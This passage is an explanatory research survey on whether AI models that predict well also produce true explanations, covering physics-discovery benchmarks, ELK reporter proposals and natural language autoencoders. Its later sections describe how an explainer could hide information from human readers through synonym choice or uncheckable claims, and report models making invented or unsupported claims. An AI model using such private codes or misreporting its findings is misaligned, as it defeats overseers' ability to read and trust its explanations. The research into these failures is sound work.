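Absorption and decay seem to be different theories, since absorption is about what space does to the pull and decay is about how long the carriers last. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out that new instruments change what people can observe, so theories that predict the same observations now may later predict different ones. If somebody in the probe's world found a way to empty the space, the pull would stop fading only if absorption were the cause. Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a theory that doesn't predict it. If people in that world already knew that space absorbs several other forces in the same way, they would have a reason to prefer absorption, even though no reading of this pull favours it.

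Without such a reason, it is safer to leave the cause out. When rival explanations differ only in claims nobody can test, Kyle Stanford advises dropping those claims and keeping the rest. The explanation would then be that the pull falls with the square of the distance and fades exponentially on a scale of ten units. This is less satisfying than an account of the cause, but the readings can support it.

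The argument that equivalent rivals are rare does not support an explainer's choice of the inverse-square law. Norton argues against the claim that no amount of evidence can settle whether a theory is true, but accepts that the evidence at hand may not settle it, especially while the theory is new. An explainer with one set of readings from one range of distances is in that position.

### A network that predicts orbits

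Researchers can also test whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also applies to problems that Kepler's description does not cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

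Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position. Its R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems held out of training. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

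A model trained on only a few examples has to fall back on what it learned earlier, and the test for Newton's law relied on this. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of the bodies (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines what happens next. The team made 100 small datasets, each pairing orbits with a different quantity calculated from the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and examined its outputs for new orbits. If what the network learned earlier had been organised around the state, each copy should have given similar outputs for orbits in similar states. Instead, the copies often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

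The team also trained the network to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test they trained it on forces from 9,000 simulated systems and collected its predictions for 1,000 others. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of these predictions. It returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three did not contain the distance at all, including

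F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

where m₁ is a mass. When a simple comparison model received the true state, the same search found the correct law in all five samples, so the search itself was capable of finding it.

The network never wrote an explanation, so these results do not show how often a written one would be false. The strange formulas describe the network after its extra training on forces, and it may have predicted orbits without using anything like them, or without computing a force at all. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse, and a network that continued each ellipse could predict as well as one that had found Newton's law.

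Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and more than 99% of the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal. They then trained one network further to draw the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. A test of legal moves can't detect a mistake about the board that doesn't change which moves are legal.

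Part of the failure with orbits came from how the team presented the data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the network had to learn from scratch which of 7,000 coordinate labels were close to one another, and learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out accurate distances or a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise to the past positions during training so that small errors did not build up.

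What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. The team tested whether a weighted sum of a network's activations could reproduce a given physical quantity. A network that saw only the last two positions had learned something like Newton's approach. The weighted sum reproduced the gravitational force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. A network that saw the last hundred had learned something like Kepler's approach. Its R² was about 0.9 for the force but about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse.

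The network that tracked ellipses predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its use of many past positions, which makes it less sensitive to noise. A developer who picked the network with the better prediction score would have picked the one that represented the force less accurately. The researchers could tell the networks apart because they knew Newton's law and could look for the force, but when the law is unknown, nobody knows which quantity to look for.

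## When the testers know the law, how often do good predictions come with a wrong explanation?

A known-law world is a simulated world whose law the testers know and the model does not, so the testers can grade the model's predictions and its explanation separately. The law F = 0.86/r² would score well at predicting new readings of the probe between r = 1 and r = 2, but badly as an explanation.

Several teams ran tests like this in 2026 and found that accurate predictions often come with a wrong or incomplete explanation. The rate depends on the model, the problem and how strictly the testers grade.

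### Twenty-two worlds with unfamiliar physics

Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds for DiscoverPhysics. In one, the force fades exponentially, as it does for the probe. In others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, or the force changes with time. A model gets up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round, it sets up the particles and chooses when to measure their positions, and the measurements have about 5% random error. The model can also propose a formula and have a program fit the constants.

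At the end, the testers run the model's code on new trajectories. They divide the code's average squared error by the variance of the trajectories, so that errors can be compared between worlds with large and small movements. A separate language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the written explanation from 0 to 10 against a rubric that experts wrote for that world.

Under the rubric for the exponentially fading force, an explanation must describe the fading, give a rough estimate of its scale and state what the properties of the two particles do to earn full marks. An explanation that describes the fading but gets the scale badly wrong earns 7 to 9 out of 10, and one that gives an ordinary power law earns 4 to 6. The false law for the probe would therefore get about half marks. A run passes a world if its error is below 0.1 and its explanation earns at least 9, which the team writes as 0.9.

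Eleven models attempted every world five times. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Model | Normalised error | Average explanation score | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.1 | 0.33 | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 9.1% |
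| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 0.29 | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5's prediction error was a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's, but its explanations were no better. The gap between the explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5's explanations were worse either. The difference in passes is larger, with Claude Opus 4.7 passing 11 worlds and GPT-5.5 passing 8.

The published figures also give a minimum for how often GPT-5.5 passed on prediction but failed on explanation. On the 11 public worlds, 35 of its 55 runs passed on prediction. Across all 22 worlds, about 24 of its 110 runs passed on both. Even if all 24 were on the public worlds, at least 11 of the 35 accurate runs, nearly a third, failed on explanation. Some of those explanations may have been mostly right, since a score of 8 out of 10 is a fail, and Wiemann and colleagues call their pass marks somewhat arbitrary.

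GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling with more rounds of experiments, up to the 16-round limit, but its explanation score hardly rose after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues think the model tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants. Claude Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving with more rounds.

Correct explanations can also come with failed predictions. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct force but failed on prediction. One of the test particles fell straight through the centre, where the force becomes enormous, and the submitted code could not handle it. In five other failed runs, Claude Opus 4.7 described the physics correctly but wrote code that did something else. A program that scores only the code would penalise these correct explanations.

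In a newer study, predictions improved greatly while explanations stayed about the same. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced EpiCompass, which makes a model keep a record of its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one. With Gemini 3.7 Flash on DiscoverPhysics, EpiCompass cut the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, while the explanation score went from 0.539 to 0.506. With a smaller model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, the error fell from 118 to 0.38 and the explanation score rose only from 0.409 to 0.424. The share of single attempts that passed still rose, from 6.1% to 15.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, because a pass also requires good predictions.

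### A false law that every experiment seemed to confirm

In one of the worlds, a particle at the centre alternately attracts and repels a probe. The force falls as 1/r and varies as a cosine in time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved this world in one run and failed in another with the same set-up except for the random seed.

In the successful run, the model measured its probes over a wide range of times and found that their velocities oscillated. It then ran longer experiments to measure the period, concluded that the force depended on time, and checked the formula with the fitting program. It submitted the correct law after four rounds.

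The failed run also began with a broad set of measurements, but the model focused on the early part of the motion, where the force has barely begun to change, and guessed a constant 1/r attraction. It then designed very short experiments, whose results fit both the guess and the true law. It tried to fit the formula, but the attempt ended in an error. The model went on to even shorter experiments, became confident and submitted the false law in the fifth round.

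Here the model chose the narrow range itself. As with the probe, holding back some of the measurements for testing would not have exposed the mistake, but the testers' own trajectories exposed it because they lasted longer.

Both leading models failed on some worlds in every run. One of these worlds contains ten invisible particles, but neither model proposed in any run that anything invisible was there. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could produce and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 proposed a spring-like pull towards the centre or fixed orbits for the visible particles.

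According to the team's analysis of failed runs, GPT-5.5 most often failed because it never considered the right kind of law (9 of its 20 failures). Claude Opus 4.7 most often failed because it did not design experiments to distinguish rival laws (8 of its 30 failures). Claude Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including its own.

### How reliable are the grades?

A count of wrong explanations is reliable only if the grader is. One published example from DiscoverPhysics appears to be a clear case of accurate predictions from a false law. Qwen3.5-397B explained a world by an inverse-square attraction with a strength of about 0.16, and its mean squared error on the test trajectories was 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 for missing the "fractional" law that governs the world.

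The explanation was probably right. Under this kind of fractional law, the force in two dimensions falls as 1/r^(3−2α), where α is a setting of the world. With α = 1/2, this is exactly an inverse-square force with strength 1/(2π), or 0.159. Wiemann and colleagues give the same calculated strength for this world elsewhere in the paper. The judge objected that an inverse-square force belongs to the standard, non-fractional law, but in two dimensions the standard law gives 1/r. The judge had credited another model for making that same point about a different world.

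In the world where the force fades exponentially, DeepSeek-R1 proposed an ordinary power law, 1/r^1.5. The judge gave it 3 out of 10, although the rubric's range for a power law without fading is 4 to 6. The two cases show that a judge given the correct answer can fail to recognise an equivalent answer worded differently, or can apply its rubric unevenly, but they don't suggest that the overall results are wrong.

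DiscoverPhysics used one judge, from the same company as the model that scored best on explanations. When the team allowed only 2, 4 or 8 rounds, the judge scored GPT-5.5's explanations above Claude Opus 4.7's, which is some evidence against favouritism.

The worlds also limit the results, because people designed them to be unusual but solvable, with at most a few dozen particles and little noise. A failure rate measured in them does not carry over directly to a laboratory, where instruments may be faulty and a short answer may not exist.

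### Better fit, but a better law?

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* describes SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. The team gathered the problems from 381 papers and gave them to 14 models in two forms.

In the first form, the model receives real data and must find a formula. Nobody has a definitive law to grade it against, so the testers score its fit to held-out data and, separately, its scientific validity. Validity is the share of requirements from the research literature that the formula meets, which can include staying positive or leveling off at high values. A formula that breaks these requirements is at least suspect, though it could meet them all and still be false.

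In the second form, a known-law world, the testers take a published formula, add or change a term, and build a simulator whose noise resembles that of the real data. The model chooses its own measurements, and a judge grades how much of the altered formula the model recovers.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compares pairs of formulas that two models produced for the same problem. The formula that fit better was also more valid in 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, where chance would give 50%. Ties in validity count as half a success, which pulls the figure towards 50%. The figure rose to 66.4% among pairs whose fit scores, which run from 0 to 1, differed by at least 0.4.

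Across the 14 models, average fit on the real data and average recovery of the altered laws have a correlation of 0.83, but across the problems that GPT-6 attempted, the correlation between the same two scores is 0.06. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would be no straight-line relationship.

More capable models tend to be better at both predicting and recovering the law. GPT-6 had the highest average on both scores and GPT-4o-mini the lowest, so how well models predict helps a good deal in choosing between them. But the problems on which GPT-6 fitted the data best were not the ones on which it recovered the law, so its good predictions on a problem are almost no help in judging whether it found the altered law for that problem.

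The figure of 0.06 is limited as evidence about single explanations because its two scores come from separate runs, one on real data and one in the simulator, and so apply to two different formulas. The figure of 53.6% is more direct because it comes from scoring the same formula for fit and validity. It is also closer to what happens in training, where the program compares several explanations of the same data. Those explanations all come from one model, so a high correlation between models does not help with that comparison.

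The best-fitting formula that any model submitted for neutron capture in gold got the physics wrong. Gold nuclei capture neutrons much more readily at certain energies, and a graph of capture against energy has a peak, called a resonance, at each of them. The formula, from Qwen3.7-Max, had a fit score of 0.73, where 0.5 equals the best published formula, but it included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that is not in the data. It met two of the five validity requirements, but it also broke a rule against hiding extra fitted numbers in the code, which reduced its validity score to zero.

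In a problem about the proton, formulas that fit real data almost equally well made very different predictions outside its range. The models had 37 measurements of how a ratio of the proton's electric properties to a standard formula changes with the momentum transferred in a collision. The measurements stopped at 1.83 on the momentum scale, while the test ran up to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini fitted several kinds of formula to the measurements, all with an error of about 0.012, but their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. It chose a smoothly declining formula that met every validity requirement and predicted slightly worse than the best published one. Eight of the 14 models scored zero for fit on this problem, and seven of those eight had perfect validity scores.

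On two other problems, GPT-5.5 either beat the published formula on real data or recovered the simulator's hidden law, but not both. For the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air over Mauna Loa in Hawaii, it beat the published formula on the real data by combining a cubic trend with yearly cycles. In the simulated version, the hidden law contained exponential growth. GPT-5.5 fitted both an exponential and a quadratic formula, then submitted the quadratic. It scored 0.25 out of 1 because it found only the trend. On a problem about how crystals bend light, GPT-5.5 fitted the real data worse than the published formula did, but recovered the whole hidden law in the simulator.

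There was better evidence that GPT-5.4-mini, which judged validity and recovery, was reliable than there was for the judge in DiscoverPhysics. Five experts graded a sample of the same answers without seeing its grades. On validity, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the experts' majority view on 92% of the requirements. On recovery, it gave the same grade in only two thirds of cases, but it was within one step on the five-step scale in 98.5%.

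### Remembered laws and missing terms

A model can also state a correct law without inferring it from the data, because it has read the law before. To measure this, SciLaws-Bench described each problem's variables to the models without showing them any data, and asked for the standard formula five times. It counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the five answers had the right structure. All 14 models recalled the formula for 11 of the problems, and none recalled it for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44.1%.

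The altered laws help distinguish remembering a published formula from discovering a new one. The models recovered at least the published formula in 92% of simulator runs on problems where every model could recall it, and in 61% on problems where none could. But they recovered the complete altered law in only 12% to 13% of runs, whether or not they could recall the original. In a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all 14 models found the textbook formula, but none found the complete altered law.

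An explainer that found the probe's inverse-square force but missed the fading would be partly right in the same way. GPT-6, the best model at finding complete altered laws, found them in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall.

NewtonBench, an earlier test, also alters familiar laws, for example by making gravity weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports that it has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) explains that the model already knows which variables matter, and that a judge decides whether its formula matches the true one, ignoring the values of the constants. A pass therefore shows that the formula has the right form, but not that the model can explain in words why the force behaves that way.

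Even on this narrower task, accuracy falls steeply with difficulty. In the tests by Yu, Feng and colleagues, Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered 94.4% of the easiest laws when it could measure the force directly, but 12.5% of the hardest ones when they were part of a larger system. The team also tried making the model run experiments designed to refute its law before submitting it. This reduced Muse-Glimmer-30B's prediction error from 0.572 to 0.408, but the share of laws it recovered stayed at 66.5%.

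Models sometimes submit a worse law than one they have already tried. SciLaws-Bench recovered the formulas that models had tried along the way and scored them on the held-out data. For GPT-5.4-mini, the best formula it had tried beat the one it submitted by an average of 0.14 in fit. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Weaker models had often found formulas about as good as those of the leading models, but lost much of that fit by submitting worse ones.

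The same happened when GPT-5.4-mini had to choose among finished answers. It solved each of the 118 problems 20 times, then picked a winner from each group of five using the problem description and the training data. In 60% of cases, another formula in the group was at least as good as the winner on both fit and validity, and better on one of them. In those cases, the model overlooked a better formula rather than giving up some fit to gain validity.

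### Correct laws without evidence, and evidence without the law

An explanation can be true by luck. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded whether a model stated the correct law and, separately, whether its own experiments supported what it wrote. Their test, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls, boxes and coloured tiles, where it can push, throw and hold objects and build simple instruments. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law differs from ordinary physics. For example, heavier objects fall more slowly, or red balls attract each other. The prompt tells the model only to explore freely and report what it learns.

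The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is given the true law and the complete record of the experiments. A report counts as a discovery only if it passes on both correctness and evidence. It passes on correctness if it identifies the law, the objects it affects and the conditions under which it applies. It passes on evidence if the recorded experiments justify every claim at the certainty stated in the report.

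GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the correct law about equally often, in 8 and 7 out of 42 runs each (19.0% and 16.7%). But the judge found GPT-6 Astra's reports supported in 97.6% of runs and Claude Opus 5's in none. As a result, GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and the other ten models made none.

One unsupported claim is enough to fail a report, so the zero does not mean that Claude Opus 5 invented everything it wrote. It also explored for 86 turns on average, against 39 for GPT-6 Astra, so it may have made more claims. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected none of Claude Opus 5's reports, but it rejected 36.1% of all the models' reports for false claims of altered laws or unsupported explanations. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled farther on it after an equal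 push. The ball was already moving before each push, so the comparison was unfair.

GPT-6 Astra scored high for evidence, but 34 of its 41 supported reports did not fully identify the law. In one, it correctly stated that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but it did not establish how the attraction changed with distance or whether other red balls behaved the same way. A cautious report like this is still useful and honest.

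In one of its successes, GPT-6 Astra got good evidence for its explanation by running a test that ruled out the alternative. When a red and a blue ball collided, they changed colour, and when they collided again they changed back. Either the balls were swapping colours or each collision was flipping red to blue and blue to red. Both explanations fit everything the model had seen, so it made two red balls collide. Swapping would leave both red, while flipping would turn both blue. They stayed red, so the balls were swapping colours.

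The judge accepts any mechanism that gives the same predictions for every action the model could take. In a test like this, absorption and decay would both count as correct explanations of the probe's fading pull.

These results depend on one judge from the same company as the only model that made any discoveries, and Yang and colleagues used no human graders to check it. Comparing the evidence with the claims is still important because it does not require knowing the law. A tester with an unexplained dataset could check a report against the record of the experiments in the same way.

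Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how models treat evidence while they work in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as identifying an unknown molecule, identifying the metals dissolved in a liquid, or working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. A language model then labelled each step of the written reasoning in a sample of the runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, a change of belief or a final commitment, and marked how the steps were connected.

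In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in 7%. On tasks that require testing hypotheses, the agent ignored evidence in 60% of records and left claims untested in 63%. A score for the final answer would not show any of this, since an agent can ignore evidence and still answer correctly.

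An agent may use a result without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so the records could overstate how much evidence the agent ignored. Human annotators agreed with the model's labels on 95.7% of a sample from 25 records, which supports the labelling but does not show whether agents used results they left unmentioned. The three models studied, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are also well behind those available by the end of 2026.

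Newer models still have this problem. Yu, Feng and colleagues examined 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at NewtonBench. In 25.1%, the model made claims that its own data did not support, such as misread or invented results, and in 15.7% it recognised conflicting evidence but did not revise its hypothesis. With EpiCompass, which made the model check each hypothesis against all its earlier experiments, these shares fell to 19.8% and 9.5%.

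## Does it help if a second model must predict from the explanation alone?

In DiscoverPhysics, the models submitted a written explanation and a separate program that made the predictions, so the program could be accurate while the explanation was wrong. Developers can make the predictions depend on the explanation by giving it to a second model that has nothing else to predict from. If the explanation leaves out something important, the second model's predictions get worse and the reward falls.

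Requiring a second model to predict from the explanation alone forces the explanation to contain useful information, but false statements can be informative too. In 2026, several teams studied explanations that a second model could use quite well, although most of the claims in them were false or unsupported.

### An explanation beside a prediction

A commenter asked Beth Barnes how imitative generalisation differs from training a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, with rewards for correct predictions and penalties for explanations that sound fishy. Barnes answered that nothing in this simpler scheme makes the explanation match the reasoning the model actually uses, so the explanation may not help predict how the model will behave in new cases. In imitative generalisation, people have to use the explanation to make the predictions.

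Suppose the explainer has worked out the probe's true law. It correctly predicts a pull of 0.0037 at r = 10, and then writes that the pull follows F = 0.86/r². The prediction earns full marks and the explanation sounds reasonable, but a reader given only the explanation would predict 0.0086. If the explainer had been scored on the reader's prediction, the false explanation would have lowered its reward.

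Zhu and colleagues' experiment on human choices lies between these two arrangements. Their model wrote its reasoning before its prediction, so the reasoning could influence the prediction. But the model could still see the choice problem, so it could have predicted without relying on that reasoning.

The team had GPT-4.1 summarise the psychological mechanisms mentioned in the resulting reasoning. The most common were risk aversion and calculating expected value (the average payoff), each of which made up roughly 29% to 36% of the separate thoughts in that reasoning. For example, a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92 has an expected value of $31.70, which is more than a certain $27. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one values equal gains, also appeared.

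Zhu and colleagues then swapped reasoning between the trained model and the original one, and had people and a language model rate the reasoning. They conclude that training improved the reasoning and that the better reasoning helped the model predict. This is some evidence that the explanations contributed to the predictions.

The model still made some false claims. After training on the artificial choices that always maximised expected value, it occasionally mentioned risk aversion, which had played no part in producing those choices, perhaps because the prompt still suggested that humans had made them.

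Zhu and colleagues suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice, because expected value appeared so often. The reward only weakly supports this, since calculating an expected value may help a model predict what people choose even if the people never calculate it. The team also doubts that this kind of training can produce new theories. A language model trained on text from before Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory would probably not have discovered it, because this kind of training mainly brings out ideas the model already has.

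### The explanation as the only channel

In the stricter arrangement, the reader receives the explanation and a distance, but not the measurements or the explainer's numbers. A fact about the pull can then improve the predictions only if the explanation conveys it. The reader must also not learn the law on its own, which is why Christiano wanted M_L to learn only from people's judgments.

People have proposed using such a reader to elicit latent knowledge. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ways to train an honest reporter and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals that would reward the reporter for being useful to another AI.

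If two plans lead to identical footage but only one involves a theft, only the direct translator's answers differ between them. Its answers therefore contain more information about what happened than the human simulator's. The proposals reward answers that help a second model with a task, most often guessing the predictor's activations. In one version, a model has to predict the second half of a video by asking the reporter questions about the first half. Rewarding answers just for being varied would not work, because the reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and describe any scene that fits the footage.

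The Alignment Research Center tested proposals by looking for situations where the training could still produce a dishonest reporter. It gave two such counterexamples for this group.

In the first counterexample, the reporter passes information through its choice of words. If an explanation has ten places where either of two synonyms would fit, the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations can encode any whole number from 0 to 1,023. In the probe's world, an explainer could write that the pull follows an inverse-square law and encode the number 10, the scale of the fading, in its choice of synonyms. A reader trained alongside it could learn the code and predict correctly at every distance, but a person would read a false law. The explainer could gain from this because the law without fading is shorter and the judge rated it more plausible.

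Rewording every explanation before the reader sees it would destroy that code. In the second counterexample, the information is in the meaning of claims that nobody can check. The Alignment Research Center's example is a claim about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. When the fading scale is below 20, the probe's explainer could write that space absorbs the pull, and when it is above 20, that the carriers decay. Rewording would preserve the difference, and no reading could show that the cause was invented.

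Developers could avoid questions about things as remote as the moon, but where someone may have tampered with the camera, the footage does not settle many relevant facts, including whether tampering occurred. The Alignment Research Center considers the second counterexample more speculative than the first, because it may be hard to compute such a code while keeping all the answers consistent, so it gave full prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeats. A related proposal, compressing the predictor's state, also has a counterexample.

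Both codes work only if the reader knows them. A person, or a model that never trained with the explainer, would read the words in their ordinary sense.

### From activations to text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use this arrangement to describe the activations of a language model, called the target (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method uses two models that both start as copies of the target.

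The verbaliser is the explainer. It receives one activation, a long list of numbers h, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a short explanation z. The reconstructor is the reader. It receives only z and outputs its own list of numbers, AR(z). Training reduces

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The team scales every activation to length 1 first.

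In each step of reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes an explanation z for each activation h in a batch and receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h from z. The reconstructor also learns from these explanations to reduce that error. Because the two models change together, they could develop a private code.

L does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. When the team started from plain copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore gave both models a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

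Claude never saw the activations, so its descriptions are guesses based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A further penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its warm start, so it acts like a prior favouring explanations in the style of those guesses.

A length limit replaces a brevity score. Each explanation has fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many of the activations come from longer texts, so the verbaliser cannot copy everything the target has read. Still, the explanations sometimes quote sentences from the text.

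The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. For instance, if guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

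### Private codes

In the early experiments, some runs without the warm start ended in garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. This is similar to the first of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the finished autoencoders by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and the loss in quality did not grow during training, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text. They expect that much more training would probably lead to hidden codes eventually.

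These tests cannot detect a code that uses false claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in stories and marketplace scenes generated from fixed templates, so that every fact was known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false claims.

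Replacing the reconstructor with one that had not trained with the verbaliser exposed the codes. For details that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. In one run, the code was in a detail that the target had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained that detail. This resembles the second counterexample, except that here the testers could check the claim.

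A reconstruction score cannot rule out such a code. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this by systematically swapping words in the explanations. Suppose a program swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swaps them back before using the text. Every reconstruction is just as good, but anyone who reads the explanations learns the wrong animal.

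Denamganaï also tested two of the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The one for Qwen2.5-7B showed no sign of a private code, since a reconstructor from another model family worked just as well from its explanations. The one for Gemma-3-12B showed some sign of one. Readers had difficulty telling true claims from false ones with both autoencoders, so private codes cannot be the main reason for that difficulty.

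### Useful explanations with false claims

Many explanations make claims about the text the target was reading, as well as about its thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims about the text for the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder. The text supported 64% of claims about its themes, 28% of claims about named people, works or other entities, and 24% of claims about specific details. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

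Most of the false claims, like this one, were related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The team therefore recommends reading the explanations for themes and repeated points, and distrusting single details.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although one of the team's tests suggested that training might reduce confabulation. In that test, deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, so true claims should have earned more reward. But the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

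In open models, training seems to make the problem worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three such models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. As the reconstructions improved, an independent reader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave better answers to questions about the text using only the explanation. But the explanations also made more unsupported claims and contained more writing defects.

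The four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models also produced explanations that were useful for prediction but mostly unsupported. The independent reader used these explanations to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options, and was right 97% to 99% of the time. But the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the explanations. Some of those claims may be true, because the test would count a correct claim about the target's private thinking as unsupported.

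In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text stated that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave three wrong names, with the surnames Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell, which all contain the letters "ell", as the real surname does. A wrong name that resembles the right one may help the reconstructor more than the true but vague statement that the text gives someone's real name.

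A true statement can also add nothing to the reward. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If the reconstructor guesses "right", the squared error is 0 when the activation points right, 4 when it points left, and 2 when it points up or down, which averages to 2. A truthful explanation that the activation is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but guessing "right" still gives an average error of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and no other guess of length 1 does better.

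Lek and colleagues reward such partial information by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. The word "horizontal" can then help the reconstructor choose among the directions that the noisy copy does not rule out. This change kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims. The new reward still does not check claims against the text, though developers could add a fact-checking term.

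### An autoencoder trained to start with falsehoods

If good reconstructions required true claims, an autoencoder that started out making false claims would have to stop making them. Researchers tested this in August 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's code and a fifth of its documents. They told Claude to write false descriptions for the warm start, then ran the usual reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the resulting claims on 1,000 new texts.

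| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim is "plausible" here if it is true of the text, though it may not be true of the target's thinking. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but over 99% of the claims from the false start remained implausible. In the ordinary autoencoder, reinforcement learning cut the share of plausible claims by nearly two thirds. Denamganaï cites the experiment as evidence that reconstruction can be good even when the claims are implausible.

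The same researchers found that training does remove some kinds of falsehood. In one test, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, then dropped it completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In another test, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each description. After 100 steps, 9% of the explanations still mentioned the city, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did.

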